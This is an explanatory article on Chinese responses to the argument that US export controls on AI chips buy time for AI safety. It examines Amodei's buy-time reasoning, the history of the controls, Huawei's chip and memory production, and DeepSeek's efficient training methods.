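# Chinese replies to the argument that denying China AI chips buys time for AI safety

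## The argument that denying China chips buys time for AI safety

Since October 2022 the United States has used export law to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The government first justified the policy on military grounds. Some Western AI developers and safety advocates defend it on safety grounds. They argue that a country with a comfortable lead in AI can slow down to make its systems safe, but could not do so if a rival were level with it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has made this argument most plainly. Chinese officials, scholars and engineers have replied to it, or to the chip controls as a whole.

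### Chips, compute and alignment

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters a little each time. This mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip can do thousands of multiplications at once. Developers link tens of thousands of chips to train one model. A trained model still needs chips whenever somebody uses it, which engineers call inference. "Compute" usually means the computing power used for training and inference. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese substitute.

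A chip's value for this work depends on how fast it calculates, exchanges data with other chips and reads from memory. A fast chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting for data, so the American rules have set limits on data speeds as well as on calculation speed.

More compute generally means a better model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei illustrates this with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding compute multipliers, which are improvements that yield the same capability from a fraction of the compute. A twofold multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million, but developers usually spend the same money, or more, on a stronger model. If the United States and China find the same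 improvements, then, the country with more chips stays ahead. Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, especially when it is very capable. This is difficult because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its parameters, and a model that behaves well in tests may still behave badly in situations the tests did not cover. Researchers work on alignment by studying the model's internal computations, training it on written principles, and looking for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Safety includes alignment but also covers misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack. Most of this work takes time before release,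 and developers feel they lack that time when a rival is close behind.

### The controls since October 2022

The rules come from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports. A company must apply for a licence to sell a controlled chip to China, and the Bureau applies a presumption of denial to the strongest chips. The first rules date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) presents them as limits on China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips "used in military applications".

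Those rules covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links, so Nvidia soon made the H800, a version with slower links, and sold it legally in China. Developers then learned to work around the slow links when training models. A second round of rules in October 2023 covered the H800 too. The new rules also applied to countries in the Middle East and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China, according to *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, a Reuters chronology from November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security again gave a military reason.

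A third round of export controls followed on 2 December 2024. Friedman and O'Casey (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that the Bureau of Industry and Security added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, and introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The Bureau also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, including some made outside the United States. By then American policy could be called compute denial, the use of law to keep a country short of advanced chips or the machines that make them.

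US policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government. JD Supra describes this deal and the rule that implemented it.

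That rule took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they score below 21,000 on the Bureau's scale of total processing performance and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Sellers must show that American customers will still have enough chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the Bureau's announcement that such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

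Reuters reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Kessler told Congress in mid-July that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was itself restricting imports to push its companies towards domestic processors. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, which cites Reuters. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but in November it said that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Part of China's shortage of American chips in 2026 was therefore Beijing's own choice, which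 makes it harder to judge the effect of American law from the number of chips that arrive.

Chinese companies could also rent chips instead of importing them, from data centres in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. A rule effective 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs licensed chips if it provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with Chinese parents. At the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 per chip, that is about 570 chips, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and formally ends the Diffusion Rule. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* reports that the Commerce Department's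 stated worries included sophisticated weapons and cyber-espionage.

In early December 2026 Congress was close to going further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track where exported chips go, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that the Overwatch bill would give Congress more say over changes to the rules, making it harder for a later administration to loosen them.

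Officials justified the chip controls by citing weapons, spying and the health of American industry. The argument that the controls buy time for AI safety comes from people outside government.

### Two years ahead, six months of it for safety

In February 2025, Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, asked Amodei how someone who had long worried about racing came to support export controls. In this debate, racing means cutting safety work or releasing models sooner because a rival might get ahead.

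Amodei told ChinaTalk that the two positions fit together. He argued that if the United States and China stay level at every stage, both have strong economic and military reasons to press on, and neither can risk stopping. The same competition makes it harder to regulate AI in the United States. Opponents of American AI safety bills had objected that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and Amodei, who wants some regulation, called this objection "absolutely correct".

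Amodei observed that a country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back, and that only going faster uses up the time it wanted for being careful. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he said; then perhaps six months could go to making American systems safe, and the US would still be ahead. This is the buy-time argument, in which denying a rival compute gives the leading country a margin, part of which it can use for safety. Amodei offered it as a guess and acknowledged that the attempt might be futile.

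Amodei could imagine a gap of two years at most, and even that would require American companies to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing their models for two years, which he thought hard but possible. He expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, so he could accept that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years and call this almost irrelevant. A Chinese reply therefore challenges the argument on its own terms if it predicts self-sufficiency in 2028, but not if it predicts it in the late 2030s.

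Amodei argued that the United States could not simply agree with China to go slower, because no authority can bind both governments the way one legislature can bind all American companies. He still favoured trying, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. He thought truly convincing evidence of danger could make agreement more feasible, but in early 2025 nobody had it. In the long run he wanted some form of international governance, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. In his account, the American lead therefore provides both time for research and leverage in a later negotiation. The leverage matters a good deal for what Chinese critics say about cooperation.

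In the January essay, Amodei supported the same policy for a different reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released R1, a model that came close to American ones on some tasks at lower cost. Amodei disagreed with the many commentators who concluded that the controls had failed. He wrote that the outcome in 2026 and 2027 would depend on whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, the world would be "bipolar", with very powerful AI in both China and the United States, and China might turn more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, with such models only in the United States and its allies. Because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead might then become a lasting one. Amodei did not propose using part of that lead for safety. In a footnote, he said the aim was to keep authoritarian countries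 from military dominance while still sharing the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

In May 2026 Anthropic itself published a longer version of the argument. *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, Washington tightens the chip controls and restricts distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese developers trail by only a few months. A section on neck-and-neck competition repeats Amodei's main point that, with a rival close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. But the paper does not set aside any of the 12 to 24 months for alignment. The "breathing room" in its favourable scenario is time for democracies to set rules and norms. The six-month figure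 remains Amodei's own. He gave it once, in conversation, and qualified it with "maybe".

Two other arguments appear in the same texts, and a reply to one is easily mistaken for a reply to all. The first is about authoritarian rule. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI for surveillance and repression on a scale that human enforcers could never manage, and would help other governments do the same. The second is military and concerns drone swarms, cyberattacks and the balance of forces. If somebody solved alignment and gave the solution to every AI developer in the world, the buy-time argument would no longer apply, but these two would still hold. If China were instead a friendly democracy with equally good AI developers, the worry about repression would go away, but the pressure to race could remain.

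The three arguments also support different policies once a lead exists. Someone who fears Chinese military power wants to keep the whole lead and preferably extend it, while the buy-time argument requires the leader to give up some of it for safety. Anthropic holds both views, which is consistent if the lead is large, but a government with a small lead would have to choose between them.

### The five premises

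Spelled out, the buy-time argument needs five things to be true.

1. Denial works. The law has to keep China short of compute in practice. Amodei told ChinaTalk that nobody had really designed the controls to keep a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that they can do more against much larger purchases, of a million chips or so, which would run to tens of billions of dollars. Smuggling can still be large: Reuters reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers full of Nvidia chips. If smuggling, rented data centres abroad or Huawei's own output make up the difference, China has no shortage, and the rest of the argument has nothing to work with.

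2. Shortage makes a lasting lead. Fewer chips must mean weaker models for a year or more. A country short of chips might keep up through compute multipliers, through distillation, or with the help of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic replies that better methods come from experiments and that experiments need compute, so an advantage in chips should compound. If this premise fails, China has fewer chips and comparable models, and the United States has paid the price of denial without getting its margin.

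3. The lead is partly spent on safety. Somebody in the leading country has to slow down, or do safety work that would not otherwise happen. The export rules place no such duty on American developers, whose nearest competitors are mostly one another. Amodei's own remedy for rivalry inside the United States is domestic law, so this premise depends on legislation that chip controls make easier to pass but do not supply. If it is false, the world gets the same hurried AI from one country instead of two.

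4. The cost to cooperation is smaller than the gain. Chip controls may make Chinese officials and researchers less willing to share warnings, agree on tests or accept common limits. Anthropic expects the reverse, that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A good deal hangs on which is right, because six months of American caution do nothing directly for the safety of the Chinese system that arrives later. Amodei said that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and somebody has to keep the channels open through which that could happen. If the premise is false, the policy makes the first powerful systems somewhat safer and the next ones more dangerous.

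5. The leader is entitled to withhold chips. This is a claim about right and wrong, and no measurement of months can settle it. Schneider pressed Amodei on it by pointing out that one-sixth of humanity lives in China. Amodei answered that American companies could sell Chinese users access to their models for drug development or energy research while refusing requests about weapons. That leaves the seller deciding what the buyer may do. If the premise is false, the policy could deliver every month it promises and still be unjust.

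The first three premises are matters of degree, since a leaky embargo may still produce a lead of some length. The lead has to be longer than the time spent on caution. With Amodei's figures, a country that has a 24-month lead and spends 6 months on caution is still 18 months ahead. At the bottom of Anthropic's range, a 12-month lead shrinks to 6. With a 4-month lead, the careful side ends up two months behind, which the policy was meant to prevent, and a government that foresees this will not spend the 6 months on caution. Anthropic itself put the American lead in May 2026 at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. If the true figure was near four, the lead was too short for the argument to apply at that time, though tighter controls might make it long enough.

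The subtraction is rough because it assumes that the follower keeps its own pace while the leader slows. A follower that learns by distilling the leader's models will also slow down if the leader holds back its releases, so six months of caution would then shorten the lead by less than six months. The loss could also be greater, for instance if AI systems were by then doing much of the research and each month counted for more than it does now. The six-month figure is also uncertain, because nobody knows how long it takes to align a very capable system. If it takes three years, no lead that Amodei considers feasible would be long enough, and chip denial could at most provide time to start on the problem.

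The argument also depends on whether the American lead would be long enough without the controls. Suppose the United States would lead by 8 months without them and leads by 14 with them. Either lead leaves room for six months of caution, so the controls add little more than extra margin. If the lead were instead 4 months without controls and 10 with them, the controls would have made those six months possible. Evidence that American models are ahead therefore does not by itself support the argument, because the lead might come more from American capital or Chinese mistakes than from export controls.

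### Who answers from China

The Chinese replies come from several groups with different audiences. Officials speak largely to Washington. When the November 2026 rule came out, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports. State media present the official position to readers at home and abroad. Policy scholars write for officials and for each other, comment in the foreign press, as Zhu Feng of Nanjing University does in the same NDTV report, and meet American counterparts in Track II dialogues, which are talks between scholars and former officials without government authority. Safety-minded scholars, who treat catastrophic AI risk as real and work on reducing it, address fellow researchers abroad and regulators in Beijing. Engineers and company executives, who experience the chip shortage first-hand, talk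 mostly to customers, investors and possible recruits. Anthropic claims that those who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, probably hoping to sway American policy, while executives at the leading Chinese AI companies admit that the shortage hurts. The claim is useful, but Anthropic competes with those companies, and an executive who wants to buy more Nvidia chips has his own reason to complain of having too few. Many of these speakers object to export controls in general and never mention Amodei's six months.

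## Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

One Chinese reply to the first premise is that denying China Nvidia's chips may hurt it for a few years, but also forces it to make its own. Once China makes enough of them, withholding Nvidia's chips will no longer hold it back.

### Who makes the claim

On 10 June 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive. The interviewers asked him about Washington's warning a month earlier that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls, which was reported in AFP's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025). In the English version, Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025), Ren replies that the Americans exaggerate Huawei's achievements and that "our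 single chips still lag behind the US by a generation". He says Huawei makes up for this with better mathematics and by joining many chips together, so there is "no need to worry about the chip issue". He says the real difficulty is education and the supply of talent, and does not claim in the interview that the controls have sped up China's progress.

Others drew that conclusion for Ren the next day. *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs* (Ma, 2025), a *China Daily* report, attributes to "industry insiders" the view that American restrictions are spurring Chinese technology. It names only one, Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecom industry association. Xiang said that Huawei's record showed the restrictions accelerating China's progress in chips, and that the industry, "tempered by years of US sanctions", was now stronger. He did not say how much faster it had moved, or compared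 with what. Neither he nor Ren mentions AI safety, and both are talking about export controls in general. But if Xiang is right, the argument that denying China chips buys time for AI safety is still weakened, because it depends on the denial lasting.

At a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. CSIS, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, describes the meeting in its early 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, but still advises taking the prediction seriously.

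Some people in the American debate also make this claim. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the controls had "stimulated China's own semiconductor development efforts" and led to a whole-of-nation push for a supply chain that could withstand them. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, quotes this testimony and explains in more detail than Xiang how the controls might have this effect.

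### How a ban could build an industry

The ban gives Huawei customers. Chinese AI developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so in an open market Huawei would have to compete with a better product. With Nvidia mostly absent, Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes. Its AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, with sales up by at least 60%, according to *Financial Times* figures relayed in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. Most of the orders are for the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in March.

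Chinese governments add to this demand with subsidies. Sun reports that the Yizhuang development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic AI chips and 30% if it does not. Hangzhou refunds 30% and 20%. Over a year of training models, the ten-point difference comes to millions of yuan, and a company that has rebuilt its engineering around the cheaper platform will find it expensive to leave. Sun argues that each tightening of American law strengthens this incentive without any new decision in Beijing, because it makes foreign chips scarcer and the subsidised domestic ones more attractive. He adds that dependence on Chinese chips would lead to failure if they became so inadequate that nobody could train a competitive model on them, but he judged in May 2026 that this had not happened.

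Sales pay for research, and Ren put Huawei's research and development budget at 180 billion yuan (about $25 billion) a year, of which 60 billion yuan goes to basic theory with no performance targets. CSIS cites a Nikkei report that Huawei was spending $1.66 billion on a centre in Shanghai to develop chipmaking equipment, and had hired former employees of ASML, TSMC and Applied Materials.

Chipmakers also learn from production. Engineers make chips, find out why some fail and adjust the machines, so a manufacturer with more orders should improve its process faster. An immature process is a serious problem for AI chips because they are large. A chipmaker prints many copies of a chip's processor, each called a die, on a wafer of silicon, and the yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one. Epoch AI, a research institute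 that published an analysis of Huawei's chip plans in 2026, gives the example of a production line where a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. A die of 800 square millimetres made on the same line would have a yield of about 12%.

SMIC, a Shanghai company, makes Huawei's chips. In early 2025 CSIS's industry sources put its yield on the Ascend 910B at about 20%. The *Financial Times* reported 40%, which those sources denied; CSIS suggests that the higher figure may have included chips that worked with reduced performance. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had a yield of about 41.5% on its equivalent process when Nvidia moved to it in 2020. SMIC was learning, but export controls restricted tools it needed to improve. According to CSIS, it was short of American inspection and measuring tools, which show engineers where the defects are. It got around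 part of this shortage by acquiring tools that other Chinese companies had bought legally for less advanced work.

More use might also improve Huawei's software. Its programming tools, called CANN, are the counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, which Nvidia and its customers have spent billions of dollars developing. Epoch AI attributes much of CUDA's quality to a feedback loop in which leading AI companies push the chips to their limits and report faults, which Nvidia then fixes. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, and they may be more willing than secretive Western companies to tell a chipmaker how their models work. Huawei has opened many of CANN's components to outside programmers, and its Ascend 950 chip has hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses.

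So far, Huawei's chips have worked better for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent its own engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly found that the Ascend 910C delivers about 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Wccftech reports that the newer 950PR supports a compact number format used by DeepSeek V4. This should help the chip run V4, but it isn't evidence that anyone trained V4 on it. CSIS notes that Google, with far more money and its own chip designers, needed two or three years to get substantial results from moving its AI work off Nvidia's software.

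### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. These counts understate the gap because Nvidia's chips are more powerful. Measured by computing power, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei. These figures compare theoretical performance, and Huawei's weaker software probably widens the gap in practice.

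The supply of processor dies does not currently limit Huawei's production of AI chips. CSIS was told that SMIC aimed to make 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process by the end of 2025. At about 80 dies a wafer and a yield of 20%, that would provide 800,000 working dies a month, enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use two each. SMIC also has to make phone chips, so Huawei could not get that many. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projects that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and concludes that China will be able to make enough dies for a large domestic market.

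High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. News of the December 2024 ban on selling this memory to China leaked that August, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million units in the last months of the year. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also obtained millions of processor dies from TSMC through shell companies. Much of its 2025 production therefore consisted of foreign parts assembled in China.

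Of the 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use a slower and more plentiful kind. The 950PR is meant for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, where slow memory matters less. Wccftech, however, describes the chip's memory as locally made high-bandwidth memory. If that is correct, China is further along in making such memory than Epoch AI believes. Forkast, a trade publication, doubts that Huawei could reach even one million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory.

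The 950 also has smaller dies than the 910C, about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, that change alone would raise the yield from about 18% to about 35%. Huawei accepted less computing power in its 2026 chip than in its 2025 one to get more working chips out of SMIC, a sensible choice for a company that can no longer use TSMC.

Ren proposes to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, and Epoch AI agrees that this is where Huawei is most competitive. Huawei's current system links 384 chips at high speed and its next one will link 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A bigger system helps a developer who needs a lot of computing power in one place, but it doesn't increase China's total computing power, because its chips come out of the same 1.5 million.

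### Where the 4% figure comes from

Anthropic's *2028* supports its case with an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures match those Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, published in December 2025. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against the decision to sell the H200 to China. He explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that he had done similar work at the US National Security Council in 2024.

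He multiplies the performance of each planned chip, taken from the two companies' published roadmaps, by the number of chips he expects each company to make. For Nvidia, he starts from 4.5 million chips in 2025 and adds 50% a year. For Huawei, he uses two sets of numbers because public estimates of its 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. The 4% and 2% come from his high case, which he considered very aggressive. In his median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

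| Year | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 chips | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | |

If Epoch AI is right about 2025, Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates of the time, matching a figure that McGuire had included mainly to be cautious. That would be some reason to take Chinese forecasts seriously. But the extra output did little to raise Huawei's share, because Nvidia's output was also growing and its chips were improving faster. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's total.

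The 4% figure compares Huawei with Nvidia, though people often read it as a comparison of China with the United States. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic production at about 80%, which would raise the Chinese total to roughly 1.1 million H100s' worth, or 5% of Nvidia's. Chinese developers also use imported, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, while in the United States, Google and Amazon make their own chips in large numbers. Anthropic cites a separate study of total compute, which estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if Washington closed the remaining gaps in the export rules. That is still a large gap, but much smaller than the 25 to 1 ratio implied by the 4% figure.

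### What the controls added

China wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. A commentary from the Asia Society dates the drive for self-sufficiency to 2014 and says Beijing has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, wasting a good part of the money. Anthropic also objects to the claim that the controls sped up this drive, noting that China's national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 strategy both came years before them.

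The Chinese state was also pushing buyers towards domestic technology before the controls. CSIS describes an order from the Communist Party's Central Office that gave government agencies and many state companies three years to get rid of foreign technology. Huawei planned to profit from the order with an AI chip that TSMC was to make in 2020, but the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia got the business instead. SMIC's 7-nanometre line started production in July 2021, more than a year before the 2022 rules, although the measures against Huawei may have sped it up. The 2022 rules can't have caused any of this, so Xiang's claim has to be about what they added.

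Without controls, Huawei would probably have better chips today, because TSMC could have kept making them. CSIS's sources say that in early 2020 ASML was about to ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits, and SMIC still has none. Li Guojie, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in February 2025 that the American blockade was preventing China from obtaining the most advanced process technology.

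But those better chips would have been made in a Taiwanese factory or with Dutch machines. "China's chip industry" can mean the quality and number of the chips that Chinese companies sell, or how much of the work happens in China. The controls seem to have held back the quality and number of chips, but they may well have sped up the move of work to China, as Chan told Congress.

The best evidence that the controls speed up China's chip industry comes from memory. Before the ban, Huawei used Samsung's high-bandwidth memory and had little reason to wait for a Chinese supplier. Now it has to rely on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses estimates in which CXMT goes from 5,000 wafers of this memory a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Under those estimates, Nvidia goes from having 73 times as much usable memory as China makes for Huawei to 11 times as much in two years.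 *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, puts Chinese memory "one cycle, not one decade" behind. A worldwide memory shortage would have given CXMT a reason to expand anyway, so the ban does not explain all of this growth, but it very likely had some effect.

Even so, the extra memory helps Huawei less than one might expect. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei, using only Chinese-made memory, could produce about a million H100s' worth of compute in 2028. That would be roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, because Nvidia's chips will be much further ahead of Huawei's by then. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia uses, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist until 2030.

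Banning chip sales to China gives Huawei customers, but banning sales of chipmaking machines and memory stops it from serving them all. Xiang's argument would be very strong if a country banned Nvidia's chips and kept selling China every machine it wanted, but it is weaker when a country restricts both, even if some banned goods get through.

Washington's decision to allow H200 sales to China is a rough test of whether American law alone protects Huawei's market. If it did, Nvidia should have won back much of its business once the law allowed it. Forkast reports that in May 2026 Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Lenovo, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. Exports were still "minimal" in July, Kessler told Congress, and Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic processors. McGuire had interpreted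 China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as almost certainly a way of bargaining for better chips. Beijing then held up most of the better chips it was offered for months, which counts against his interpretation unless it was holding out for even better ones.

By the middle of 2026, Huawei had a protected market whether or not the United States allowed AI chip sales to China. This weakens the case for selling, since letting Nvidia back in would not necessarily take customers from Huawei. But the controls may still have done harm. Several years of frequently changing American rules may be why Chinese officials no longer want to depend on Nvidia, and another change in the rules cannot easily undo that.

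Much of the harm from the controls falls on Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge", and who dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. If he is right that they would not, the claim that controls speed up China's chip industry is much weaker. But he is a would-be buyer of the chips, so he may have an interest in dismissing that worry.

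### Why the answer depends on when powerful AI arrives

Amodei agrees with the Chinese critics that China will eventually catch up, but he thinks this will take 10 to 15 years, well past 2030, the latest date he gives for the critical period. In its paper, Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028. Ren told the *People's Daily* that AI will develop over "decades and centuries", just before telling readers not to worry about chips. Because their timelines for AI differ, Amodei and Ren could agree on every production figure and still disagree about the controls.

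Forecasts for the years up to 2030 support Amodei's argument. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then and doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before the decade ends. Huawei's main hope of making up for the lack of these machines is to stack layers of circuits, which Chinese companies can attempt partly because American rules do not cover many of the tools. Huawei should start using stacking in its Ascend chips in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to do the same with finer circuits. In a scenario that is deliberately optimistic about Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100s' worth of compute in 2030. That would be an enormous increase, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

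Ren's forecast of 70% self-sufficiency in 2028 measures where the parts come from, not how much compute China makes. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, even though 2028 falls within his critical period. China could reach 70% on time and still make 1% as much compute as Nvidia. American law would then control much less of the supply chain, but China would still be short of compute.

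If the decisive years come in the late 2030s, the controls look much worse, though how much worse depends on how they affected China's chip industry. If they only delayed it, the delay will have ended before it mattered, and the United States will have lost some sales without gaining useful time. If they pushed China to build a complete supply chain sooner, no foreign government will be able to cut off its industry in 2038. Without the controls, China might still be buying from TSMC and ASML then, and Washington could impose its embargo when extra time was most valuable. In this second case the controls would be counterproductive as well as wasteful, and the growth of Chinese memory production suggests that this case is at least partly true.

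Holding the embargo back until then would also have been risky, because Chinese companies might have anticipated it and stockpiled during the ten-year wait. When the plan for the memory ban leaked in August 2024, they needed only about four months to buy the stock that kept Huawei's production going into 2026.

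## Whether efficient models erode the American lead

The second premise is that a shortage of chips gives the United States a lasting lead. The main Chinese reply is that even if the shortage lasts for years, better methods may let China's developers manage with fewer chips. People who make this argument usually point to DeepSeek.

### A Chinese engineer answers Amodei

Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek drew much discussion in the Chinese AI industry. One widely shared reply, by an unnamed engineer, appears in English in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. He argues that DeepSeek succeeded through good engineering, not a miracle, and that the knowledge behind advanced AI has spread too far for anyone to reverse. He concludes that export controls can change the pace of AI development but cannot keep China out of it.

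The engineer does not mention safety, but if controls cannot preserve a lead, there is nothing to spend on it.

### What DeepSeek-V3 did and what it cost

The engineer says any team with enough money and skill could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025, and DeepSeek happened to get there first. He credits DeepSeek with pushing known techniques to their limits but says it created no new mathematics.

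The model to examine is V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. R1, which caused the excitement a month later, is V3 with a second stage of training called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Amodei thinks making R1 from V3 probably cost very little.

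According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. V3 contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token, so it needs far less calculation than an ordinary model of its size. A known weakness of this design is that some experts get most of the work while others get very little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, which makes the model slightly worse at its main task. DeepSeek relies very little on this penalty and instead keeps adjusting V3 to pick overused experts less often and underused ones more often.

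DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the data that a model stores about every earlier token as it writes. The journalist Lily Yu, whose July 2024 interview with Liang Wenfeng is translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, reported that this method cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the common design's. DeepSeek did part of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take up less memory and are faster to process.

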